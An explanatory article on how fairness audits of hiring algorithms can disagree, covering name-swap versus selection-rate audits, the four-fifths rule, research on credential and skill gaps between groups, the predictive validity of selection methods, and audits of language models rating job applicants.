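# Qualification gaps from systemic inequity in fairness audits of hiring algorithms

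## How can a hiring algorithm pass one fairness audit and fail another?

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants, or advises recruiters on doing so. A fairness audit tests whether the software disadvantages applicants of a particular race, sex or other group. Auditors mainly do this by changing the name on a résumé to see whether the score changes, or by counting how many applicants from each group get through. An algorithm that ignores names will pass the first test. It can still fail the second if the groups have different qualifications when they apply, for example because one group had worse schools or fewer chances at a first job.

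### What the software does

Hiring has roughly four stages, which *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) lists as sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening (choosing whom to interview), interviewing and selection. Screening matters most for the fairness audits described here, because a low score at that stage can end an application before anyone has read it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

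The most familiar tools extract information from résumés and score it against the job description. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) places this technique in both sourcing and screening. Vendors also sell personality evaluations and tests of knowledge and experience, according to *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024). A large language model can process an applicant's whole file at once. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues gave several models a job description, a résumé and the transcript of a recorded interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

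Bommasani and colleagues analysed records from 2018 to 2022 from pymetrics, a vendor that assessed applicants with games instead of résumés. Its 16 online games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 were labelled "recommend" and scores below it "do not recommend". Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look further at someone the model had not recommended.

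A hiring algorithm produces a simple output, even from complex input. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives as examples a score for technical skills, a tag based on key words, a recommendation to interview a candidate, and a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job.

### Qualifications, credentials and proxies

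A *qualification* is a capacity to do the job well. A *credential* is a résumé entry that an employer takes as evidence of a qualification, such as a degree or three years in a similar post. A bookkeeper who learned the trade in a family shop may have the qualification without the credential, and some people with a bookkeeping diploma do the job badly. Résumé software works from credentials, and neither software nor people can observe qualifications directly at the screening stage.

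The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978), which US federal agencies wrote for employers, count education and work experience requirements as selection procedures, along with written tests, probationary periods and casual interviews.

A *qualification gap* is a difference between groups in how qualifications or credentials are distributed among applicants. The term can refer to a gap in credentials or a gap in what applicants can do, and groups can have either one with little of the other.

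A *proxy* is a feature that reveals group membership and can stand in for it. First names are an obvious example, and Bommasani and colleagues mention Jamal. They also mention softball as a hobby, which hints at the applicant's sex. Some entries are both credentials and proxies. A degree from a women's college, for example, is evidence of education but also indicates the applicant's sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed college names from their applications partly for that reason.

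### Two kinds of audit

A *matched-résumé audit*, which social scientists also call a correspondence audit, keeps the application fixed and changes only signs of group membership, usually the name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the original design, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real job postings and compare how often employers call back. Software is easier to audit this way because the auditor can rerun the same file under another name, and researchers have done this with language models on a large scale.

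This audit tests for *direct discrimination*, which means treating an applicant differently because of group membership, with all else about the applicant fixed. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if someone treats her worse than others in some respect and her race explains the worse treatment. A textbook chapter, *Testing discrimination in practice*, describes most such audits more narrowly, as attempts to test for blindness, which means that the decision maker does not directly use the sensitive attribute.

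An *outcome audit* compares selection rates between groups in an actual or realistic applicant pool. The auditor alters nothing and counts. A group's *selection rate* is the proportion of its applicants who move forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Some laws, including New York City's, require this calculation. In a hypothetical example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an algorithm selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool produces scores with no cut-off, the city instead uses a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The data should come from real use of the tool, but auditors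 may use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant result.

The usual threshold in the United States is the *four-fifths rule* from the federal guidelines. Enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a substantially different selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. This is a rule of thumb, and the Code of Federal Regulations allows exceptions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

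The rule's official standing is uncertain, though its arithmetic can be used either way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* said that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

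### One rule, two results

Suppose that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. In group A, 50% hold a certain credential, and in group B, 30% do. A screening rule advances 80% of applicants with the credential and 20% of those without it. The rule does not use group membership. It selects the 80% of credential holders using other résumé details, which are equally common in both groups.

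| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Credential holders | 500 | 300 |
| Holders who advance (80%) | 400 | 240 |
| Applicants without the credential | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, advance (20%) | 100 | 140 |
| Total who advance | 500 | 380 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |

The impact ratio for group B is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. That is below 0.8, so an outcome audit flags the rule.

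Small numbers do not explain the result away. The standard check, which Bommasani and colleagues apply alongside the four-fifths threshold, divides the difference in selection rates by the difference one would expect from chance:

z = (s_A − s_B) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) ]

In this formula, s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups pooled, here 0.44. The result is about 5.4, far above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With the same percentages but only 100 applicants in each group, the result would be about 1.7, and an auditor applying both tests would pass the rule.

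The matched-résumé audit resubmits each application from group B with a name typical of group A, and vice versa. The rule doesn't use names, so its decision stays the same for all 2,000 applications. The measured effect of group membership is zero, and the rule passes.

It is tempting to think that one of the audits must have gone wrong, but both are correct. The name swap shows that no applicant would have fared differently under another name. The count shows that applicants from group B advance less often. Both statements are true of the same rule, and a little algebra makes plain why. If c is the share of a group that holds the credential, the group's selection rate is

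0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

Group membership enters the formula only through c. The 12-point difference in selection rates is the 20-point difference in credentials multiplied by 0.6, the rule's weight on the credential. If either factor were zero, the impact ratio would be 1. A greater weight on the credential lowers the ratio, which would fall to 0.6 if the rule advanced only credential holders. The name swap cannot detect this effect because the auditor copies everything except the name, including the credential.

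The disparity in the example above arises because a rule that rewards the credential is applied evenly to a pool in which the groups hold it unevenly. The software doesn't need to infer anyone's group, and the credential would be a poor way to do so. Of the 800 people who hold it, 300 belong to group B, so anyone who assumed that every holder was in group A would be wrong more than a third of the time. Hidden inference can happen in other cases, and it worries Gaebler and colleagues. They imagine a system that removes names and pronouns before rating applicants. An experiment that changed the names would correctly find that they have no effect, but they write that this would offer limited assurance, since other parts of the application can still reveal group membership.

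The outcome audit also has a limitation, because an impact ratio cannot by itself distinguish a biased algorithm from a difference in the pool. A different rule might read names and cut the chances of everyone in group B by 12 percentage points. If half of each group held the credential, that rule would advance 68% of group B's holders and 8% of the rest, or 38% overall, while group A stayed at 50%. The selection rates and impact ratio would be identical to those in the first case, although only this rule penalises people for their names. Gaebler and colleagues use matched applications for this reason.

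The results can also be reversed. If the 12-point penalty stays but 60% of group B holds the credential, group B's selection rate rises to 44% and its impact ratio to 0.88. The rule then clears the four-fifths threshold even though it marks down every applicant with a group B name, and only the matched-résumé audit detects this. *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a pass on any one fairness test as proof that the system is fair, and the chapter's advice applies to both kinds of audit.

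### What the numbers leave open

Whether the original rule is unfair depends on where the credential gap came from, whether the credential tracks ability, and whether the employer should be held responsible for the gap. Further counting or name-swapping will not determine whether the rule is unfair.

Suppose the credential is two years of experience, and group B has less of it because earlier employers turned its members away. The rule then carries the effects of those refusals into a new decision. Economists call this *systemic discrimination*, meaning a disparity in one decision caused by direct discrimination in other decisions, through the attributes that those decisions shaped. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) recounts a two-stage hiring example by the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas. Finding that the hiring manager does not discriminate directly doesn't settle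 whether the process as a whole discriminates systemically. Audits are poorly suited to answering that question because they typically examine a single episode, such as one job search, and miss what accumulates over a life, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) observes.

But a gap can have more innocent causes. People in the two groups may have preferred different careers. Or the employer may have made a special effort to recruit beginners from group B, which lowers the share of credential holders among that group's applicants and so worsens the employer's impact ratio. The four-fifths rule includes an exception for special recruiting programmes to cover cases like this.

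In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the test for any screening device under civil rights law, old or new, is whether it measures what the job requires. The same audit results are compatible with very different answers. If everyone with the credential can do the job and nobody without it can, then capable applicants advance at 80% in both groups, and group B's lower overall rate reflects a real difference in qualifications. If the credential has nothing to do with ability in either group, capable applicants from group A advance at 50% and equally capable ones from group B at 38%. Neither audit can distinguish these cases, because neither uses data on how people perform once hired. Most real credentials presumably fall somewhere in between.

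Even if the facts about ability were settled, people could still disagree about the employer's responsibility. If a credential predicts performance very well and the gap comes entirely from bad schools, one view is that the employer has done nothing wrong. It did not run the schools, it judged every applicant by the same relevant standard, and the unequal selection rates reflect a real difference that somebody else should fix. This view has professional support. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* discusses psychologists' testing principles that call for practitioners to look for and reduce bias in prediction but explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes. The opposing view is that an employer who rewards a credential, knowing that one group had far less chance to earn it, denies a job to people who were already denied good schooling, and that this second loss is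 no smaller because the employer meant no harm.

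## How does disadvantage become a difference in qualifications?

Disadvantage can make a person less able to do a job, or leave her just as able but with less evidence of her ability. Someone whose school taught little mathematics may struggle as a bookkeeper, while someone who learned bookkeeping in a family shop has the skills and lacks only the diploma. Résumé software may well give both the same score.

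*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of effects that earlier discrimination can have. An effect is technological if it changes how productive a worker is, and informational if it changes only the signals an employer uses to judge productivity. Being denied a first job can have both effects, because a year in that job would have taught the applicant skills and added a line to their résumé.

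Employers have a selfish reason to care whether an applicant can't do the job or merely can't prove that they can, because rejecting the applicant loses them a good worker only in the second case.

### Skills before working life

Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, tried to measure how much Black and White Americans differ in skill before employers can influence their skills. They used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964. In 1980, over 90% of them took a set of tests that includes the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), the US military's entrance test of reading and mathematics. Neal and Johnson kept only those born after 1961, who were 18 or younger when they took the tests. Hardly any had started college or full-time work, so discrimination by employers or colleges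 could not have directly lowered their scores.

The researchers then compared hourly wages in 1990 and 1991, when the same people were 26 to 29. In simplified form, their equation was

ln(wage) = α + β·Black + γ·Hispanic + δ·age + θ·AFQT + error

The coefficient β is the difference in log wages between Black and White workers of the same age and score. Neal and Johnson estimated it separately for men and women, with the score, without it, and with years of schooling in its place.

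| Held fixed | Black–White gap, men | Black–White gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.244 | −0.185 |
| Age and years of schooling | −0.196 | −0.155 |
| Age and AFQT score | −0.072 | +0.035 |

Black men earned about 22% less an hour than White men of the same age, but only 7% less than White men with the same score. Black women earned 17% less than White women of the same age, but slightly more than White women with the same score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Black men scored about one standard deviation below White men on average, and a difference of that size corresponded to 0.172 in log wages. Subtracting this from the original gap of 0.244 leaves 0.072, so the score accounts for about 70% of the men's gap. Years of schooling, which is what a résumé would show, account for only a fifth.

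Neal and Johnson trusted the men's figures more than the women's. Only women with jobs have wages to compare, and they may differ from women without jobs in ways that vary by race. A similar problem affects the men, since more Black than White men were out of work, so Neal and Johnson treated the men without work as very low earners and compared medians. This produced a larger gap, about 30%, and the score explained just over 60% of it.

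All of this depends on the test measuring skill equally well in both groups. Neal and Johnson relied on a 1991 study by the National Academy of Sciences, which compared recruits' scores with their later performance in 23 military occupations. Experts split the job of a Marine rifleman, for example, into 15 tasks and many smaller steps, and observers marked each step yes or no. The median correlation between score and performance was .38. The test predicted performance about equally well for Black and White recruits, and if anything it slightly overestimated how well Black recruits would do. But everyone in the study had already scored well enough to enlist, so it is weaker evidence about people with low scores.

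Neal and Johnson regard the AFQT as a test of learned skill rather than innate ability, so they looked for differences in upbringing that could explain the gap in scores. Family circumstances that affect how easily parents can invest in a child's skills explained roughly a third of the gap, and measures of the school environment explained part of the rest. Neal and Johnson add that past and current discrimination against Black families shapes those family circumstances. But a regression that includes parents' education and income cannot measure how much discrimination reduced either, and it leaves much of the score gap unexplained. Discrimination may therefore have contributed to a gap that exists before hiring, but it need not have.

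The 70% figure is also specific to its period. Neal and Johnson compare it with a 1973 study of men drafted during the Korean War, in which the test score explained only a quarter of the racial gap in 1964 earnings. Black men at that time got much less extra pay for extra skill. The people in Neal and Johnson's sample are now in their sixties, and the proportion may have changed again.

One objection is that children who expect unfair pay may put less effort into learning in the years before the test. *Labor Market Discrimination and Racial Differences in Premarket Factors* (Carneiro, Heckman and Masterov, 2003) examines this possibility.

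### More schooling at the same score

Lang and Manove (2006), in *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination*, used the same survey and complicated this result. Black respondents had about three quarters of a year less education than White respondents on average. But among people with the same AFQT score, Black men had about 1.2 years more education than White men, and Black women had about 1.3 years more than White women. Lang and Manove cite similar findings from another national survey, in which Black students were more likely than White students with the same reading and mathematics scores to stay in high school and to begin college.

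For this generation, barriers to entering college are unlikely to explain the whole attainment gap. The gap is associated with differences in what students had learned by their teens. Black students may still have faced obstacles to college that White students did not, but if so, many overcame them.

Lang and Manove tested whether Black students had extra schooling because they attended worse schools and needed more years to reach the same score. They added measures of school quality, such as teachers' education and the number of library books, and then tried the proportion of disadvantaged pupils, the dropout rate and attendance. The difference in schooling barely changed. They do not conclude that school quality is unimportant, because people from better schools had both higher scores and more education. The two effects seem to cancel out in comparisons of people with equal scores.

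Lang and Manove's preferred explanation for the extra schooling is that employers find it harder to judge what Black applicants can do, especially those with little education. Employers therefore put more weight on a diploma when the applicant is Black, which gives Black students more reason to get one. If so, the extra schooling should be greatest among people of middling ability. This fits the data for men, where the difference peaks at about 1.3 years just below the average score and disappears towards the extremes. It fits less well for women, because the difference persists even at very high scores.

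If Black men have more schooling than White men with the same score, they should earn more, but they don't. When Lang and Manove held both the score and schooling fixed, a wage gap of about 15% returned. Lang and Manove give an example of how a comparison at equal scores can miss discrimination. Suppose employers pay every Black worker what they would pay a White worker with one year less education, and every Black worker responds by staying in school an extra year. Black and White workers of equal ability will then earn the same, although employers are underpaying every Black worker for their education.

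Neal and Johnson had anticipated the suggestion but left schooling out because discrimination can affect how long people stay in school and because years of schooling are a poor measure of skill. When they did include it, their six estimates of the men's gap ranged from 0.054 to 0.093, with a median of 0.075, so their main result hardly changed. Lang and Manove used wages from 1996 to 2000, when most of the men were in their thirties, and kept a group of low-income White respondents that Neal and Johnson had dropped.

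The better equation depends on why Black students stayed in school longer. If employers discount Black workers' diplomas, the equation should hold schooling fixed to show the discount. If a year of school taught Black students less, comparing workers with equal years of schooling would make Black workers look underpaid when they are less skilled. Lang and Manove's tests of school quality count against the second explanation, though they rely on library books and teachers' degrees, which are crude measures of what children learn.

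The two papers also start from different gaps, so their percentages can't be subtracted from each other. Neal and Johnson find that skills acquired by age 18 explain about 70% of the whole wage gap between Black and White men. Lang and Manove find that test scores explain slightly less than half of the gap between Black and White men with the same schooling. Both papers trace a large part of the disparity to differences that exist before the first job, but neither explains all of it. Lang and Manove leave open whether the rest is due to discrimination or an unmeasured difference.

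These studies measure pay, so they do not show how much of a hiring gap arises before hiring. But they show that a gap in credentials can be a poor measure of a gap in skill. In this survey, the groups differed by less than a year of schooling but by a full standard deviation in test scores, so a screening tool that counts years of education would show a smaller gap than a skills test would.

### First jobs, references and gaps

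An employer who turns away a beginner also denies her the experience that the next employer will ask for. Bohren and colleagues traced this effect in a two-round hiring experiment with US automotive firms. The loss can last, because someone who finds a first job a year late will, other things equal, have a year less experience on every later application. It is less clear whether gaps between groups widen with age. Neal and Johnson cite census research in which the Black–White wage gap narrowed over the working lives of people born before 1940 and widened for those born later.

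Candidates with the same record can still have different evidence presented about them. Bohren and colleagues gave male or female names to fictitious résumés and used a large language model to write a recommendation letter for each. The letters for men and women used different language, as earlier researchers had found with letters for similarly qualified men and women. Real hiring managers then judged three sets of applications: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters, and women with letters written for women. The managers assigned the men wages 21% higher than they assigned the women with letters written for women. When men and women had the same letters, the differences in wages and in the chance of being hired shrank and were no longer significant. The women's résumés showed no less ability than the men's, so essentially the whole disparity came from how the letters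 described them.

Time out of work is harder to interpret. In Neal and Johnson's sample, about 9% of Black men and 2.5% of White men in their late twenties reported not working at all since their previous interviews, one to two years earlier. Black men were less likely to have worked than White men at most levels of AFQT score, so the difference in measured skill can't be the only cause. A long period without a job may also make people less qualified, as their skills fade and software changes. But a résumé with a two-year gap rarely shows whether the applicant was ill, studying, in prison or unable to find a job, and the employer may assume the worst.

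A gap in work history can mean different things because some people leave work to care for children. Neal and Johnson were willing to assume that men without work had been offered below-average wages for their skills. They declined to assume this about women, because child care keeps some women at home who could earn good money. A gap in a mother's work history is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than the same gap in a man's, and a screening rule that penalises all gaps equally does not account for this difference. The mother's gap may or may not reflect disadvantage, since some parents want to stay at home and others do so because they cannot find or afford child care.

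Criminal records are similarly ambiguous. Suppose two groups commit offences at the same rate, but police stop and charge one group more often. That group will have more convictions, and the difference will reflect policing. If the groups offend at different rates, the records reflect conduct, whatever caused it. In either case, a conviction may matter a great deal for a job handling cash but very little for one driving a forklift.

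Some gaps in experience involve no injustice. Different career choices can produce them, and so can age, since a younger group will have worked fewer years. How freely people made those career choices is debatable, but a work history does not show what alternatives they had. Bohren and colleagues allow for such gaps by separating the effects of discrimination elsewhere from differences that arise outside the set of decisions under study, though the researcher decides which decisions belong in that set.

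### Do degrees and experience predict good work?

A credential gap matters most to an employer when the credential predicts performance. Psychologists measure this as *validity*, the correlation between what an employer knows about applicants and how well they later do the job. A validity of 0 means the information is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

For years, the standard reference was Schmidt and Hunter's (1998) review of 19 selection methods. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain why their 2022 reanalysis found lower validities for many of the methods. They list each method's validity alongside the average difference between Black and White people's scores, in standard deviations. Some of these differences were measured in employees or mixed samples rather than applicants.

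| Selection method | Validity | Black–White difference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | .33 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .31 | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | .19 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | .07 | 0.49 |

Years of experience rank near the bottom of the full list. The older review gave them a validity of .18, but that figure was based on time in the current job, whereas the new one is based on experience before hiring, which is what a recruiter sees. In the most thorough study of prehire experience, *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of .06 with job performance across 44 samples and 11,785 workers. They caution employers against selecting people on such measures unless better evidence emerges.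 But they found that experience predicts performance somewhat better when workers have just started, and that experience of specific tasks predicts how well people do in training.

A correlation of .07 is very weak. If experience and performance both follow a normal distribution, the more experienced of two randomly chosen workers will be the better performer about 52% of the time. With a structured interview, the higher scorer will be the better performer about 64% of the time.

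Screening on a weak predictor can still exclude many people. Suppose an employer sets its minimum experience at the level of the median White applicant. Half of the White applicants will pass. If the group difference in the applicant pool is 0.49 standard deviations, only about 31% of Black applicants will pass, and the impact ratio will be 0.62, well under the four-fifths threshold. The expected difference in performance, given this difference in experience, is 0.07 × 0.49, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is a very small gain for the employer compared with the difference in selection rates.

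These are averages, and experience surely matters more in some jobs than others. Sackett and colleagues report enough variation between settings that validity would be above .21 in roughly one in ten of them. Counting years also ignores how well someone did the work. And the studies only include people who got the job. An employer who hired a beginner probably saw some other strength in her, which would make experience look less useful among employees than it is among applicants.

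This last problem is a version of *range restriction*, the subject of the main dispute over Sackett and colleagues' work. If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the scores of its employees will be bunched together, and the correlation between score and performance will be lower than it would be among all applicants. Where the employer selected directly on the test, the textbook correction is

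r_c = (r/u) ÷ √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Here r is the correlation among employees, and u is the standard deviation of scores among employees divided by that among applicants.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object that earlier reviewers took values of u from studies that tested applicants and applied them to all studies, although about 80% of studies tested existing employees. Most of those employees had got their jobs on some other basis, so their scores were much less bunched. They argue that range restriction is substantial in such studies only if the test correlates above .70 with whatever the employer originally used and the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants. They made no correction where they had no sound estimate of u, which is the main reason the estimated validity of cognitive tests fell from .51 to .31. They also cite a newer meta-analysis of studies from this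 century that puts it at .23.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that Sackett and colleagues' advice would discourage corrections even in future studies that need them, and gives typical values of u of about .70 for cognitive tests and .90 for personality traits. In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues agree that a correction is proper when the information for it exists, but still hold that figures from applicants cannot be assumed to apply to employees.

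The dispute matters much more for cognitive tests than for experience. With u at .70, the formula would raise the validity of cognitive tests from .31 to .42 and that of experience from .07 to .10. Even if the critics are right, years of experience predict performance poorly.

Less is known about how well degrees predict job performance. Sackett and colleagues' list omits education. Schmidt and Hunter's included it, but the research behind it gave too little detail for anyone to recalculate the figure. On average, people with more education do somewhat better at the core tasks of their jobs. Grades have a correlation of about .21 with job performance and .34 with performance in training, so they are more informative than years of experience. Neal and Johnson found that, before they accounted for test scores, each extra year of schooling went with about 6% higher pay for men and 9% for women.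 But pay is not a measure of job performance. If employers use a degree as a sign of ability, graduates will earn more even if their courses taught them nothing useful for the job.

### The trouble with supervisors' ratings

Most validity studies measure job performance with supervisor ratings. These ratings are noisy, and Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones. Researchers adjust for this noise by assuming the errors are random, so the adjustment doesn't correct for a supervisor who consistently underrates one group.

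*A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006), a meta-analysis of 146 studies, found that measured performance favoured White workers by 0.27 standard deviations, about a third of the 0.79 gap in cognitive test scores. If the test had a validity of .31 and predicted performance equally well for both groups, we would expect a similar performance gap of 0.24 (0.31 × 0.79). An employer who selects on test scores alone can therefore produce a much larger disparity than the difference in performance would.

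Bias could also explain some of the 0.27. McKay and McDaniel describe a 1985 review in which White supervisors rated White workers higher by 0.37 standard deviations, while Black supervisors rated Black workers higher by 0.45. Only 14 of the samples had Black raters, and the review mixed laboratory experiments with real workplaces, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Some supervisors may instead inflate Black workers' ratings because they fear a lawsuit.

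One way to look for bias is to compare supervisors' ratings with objective records, such as units produced or days absent. If supervisors were underrating Black workers, the Black–White gap should be larger in the ratings than in the records. McKay and McDaniel report three earlier reviews that made this comparison, by Ford and colleagues, Chung-Yan and Cronshaw, and Roth and colleagues. The figures below are Black–White differences in standard deviations, and a positive number favours White workers.

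| Review and type of performance | Objective record | Supervisor's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues (1986), all types | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw (2002), all types | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Roth and colleagues (2003), quantity of work | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Roth and colleagues (2003), job knowledge | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Roth and colleagues (2003), absenteeism | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Chung-Yan and Cronshaw's results suggest that supervisors' ratings exaggerate the gap in job performance, Roth and colleagues' results suggest that the ratings understate it, and Ford and colleagues found no difference between objective and subjective measures. One problem is that the two kinds of measure often cover different things. Gaps tend to be larger for knowledge and technical tasks, which tests measure well, than for helpfulness or attendance. Some of Roth and colleagues' comparisons rest on only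 a few studies.

Biased ratings can make a useless credential look useful. Suppose a workforce has two equally sized groups, one with half a standard deviation less experience than the other, and experience has no effect on how well people work. If supervisors underrate the less experienced group by 0.27 standard deviations, a study of the whole workforce will still find a correlation of about .03 between experience and rated performance, nearly half the validity that researchers report for experience. Analysing each group separately would remove this spurious correlation, but many studies have too few minority workers to do so.

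The same problem affects checks on whether a test is fair. If a test underestimates Black applicants, and their supervisors later underrate them too, the test will appear to predict accurately. The National Academy of Sciences study avoided this by having observers mark each step of a task as done or not done. But as Sackett and colleagues point out about military research of this kind, soldiers who are observed briefly are probably trying their hardest. Performance in ordinary work over months also depends on how much effort people make, which a manager can influence.

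Working under a biased manager can lower minority workers' performance. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2016), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied cashiers in a French grocery chain whose schedules assigned them to different managers almost at random. The cashiers were new hires on six-month trial contracts at 34 stores, according to *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The researchers identified managers biased against minorities with an implicit association test, which infers bias from how quickly people pair words or images. Minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers when they worked under those managers. Majority cashiers showed no such change. The biased managers seem to have interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in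 less effort.

Managers' bias affected the cashiers' scanning speeds, even though the speeds were measured objectively. On average, minority cashiers performed as well as their colleagues, but on days with unbiased managers they did significantly better. An employer who looked only at the averages would therefore have underestimated them.

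## What do audits with matched résumés find, and what do they miss?

In a matched-résumé audit, both versions of an application contain the same evidence of ability, so the auditor can test whether the name matters without having to measure job performance, which is difficult.

### Employers

In the best-known audit, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with distinctively White names and about 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names, so a White name brought roughly 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses both results as a human benchmark for language models.

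Excellent credentials don't necessarily cancel the effect of an applicant's name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an audit by Gaddis in which Black graduates of universities such as Harvard and Stanford got only as many callbacks as White graduates of much less selective ones.

Most audits also cannot detect discrimination that occurs after the callback. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* cites a review of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 continued as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination between the callback and the offer.

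### Language models

Gaebler and colleagues ran an outcome audit and a matched-résumé audit on the same applicants. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. About 45% of these applicants were Black, 39% White and 10% Hispanic, and two thirds were women. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to rate applicants.

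Gaebler and colleagues started with the outcome audit, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The result depended on the cut-off. If only applicants with a 5 had advanced, Black and Hispanic applicants would have advanced more often than White applicants, and women more often than men. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants would have advanced more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, and women and men about equally often. With a cut-off of 3, there was hardly any difference. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers had no independent measure of who was better qualified.

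They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three comparable Texas universities, chosen at random. To check that the models could infer race and sex from the edited applications, they had the models guess both for each applicant. In most cases, more than 90% of the guesses matched the intended group.

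Across eight models, applications with women's names scored somewhat higher than the same applications with men's names. Black, Hispanic and Asian names generally scored somewhat higher than White names, though the gap was smaller in models from the French company Mistral. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow EEOC guidelines, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia.

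So with a cut-off of 4, GPT-3.5 advanced White applicants more often, even though a White name slightly lowered an application's average score. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio might have missed the name's effect and concluded that the model was biased against Black applicants.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this research, reports the same general pattern. Its *Supplemental Material* covers 11 models and converts the score differences into hiring-rate differences of a few percentage points, which are largest at the highest cut-offs. Almost all the models could violate the four-fifths rule at some cut-off when they rated the real applicants.

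Gao and colleagues used fictitious applicants and many more jobs. For each of about 6,000 entry-level job postings, they created four pairs of candidates, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

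In such a design, only pairs with two different answers show an effect. For the May 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the White candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, which is larger than the gap Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. For sex, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women.

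In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues report a more complicated pattern. They created about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. These differences are small, but many applicants may score close to a cut-off. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men's chance of advancing fell by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's rose by 1.7.

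An audit that pooled men and women would have missed most of this. A Black name added about 0.16 points among women and subtracted 0.30 among men, so with equal numbers of each, its average effect would be only −0.07 points.

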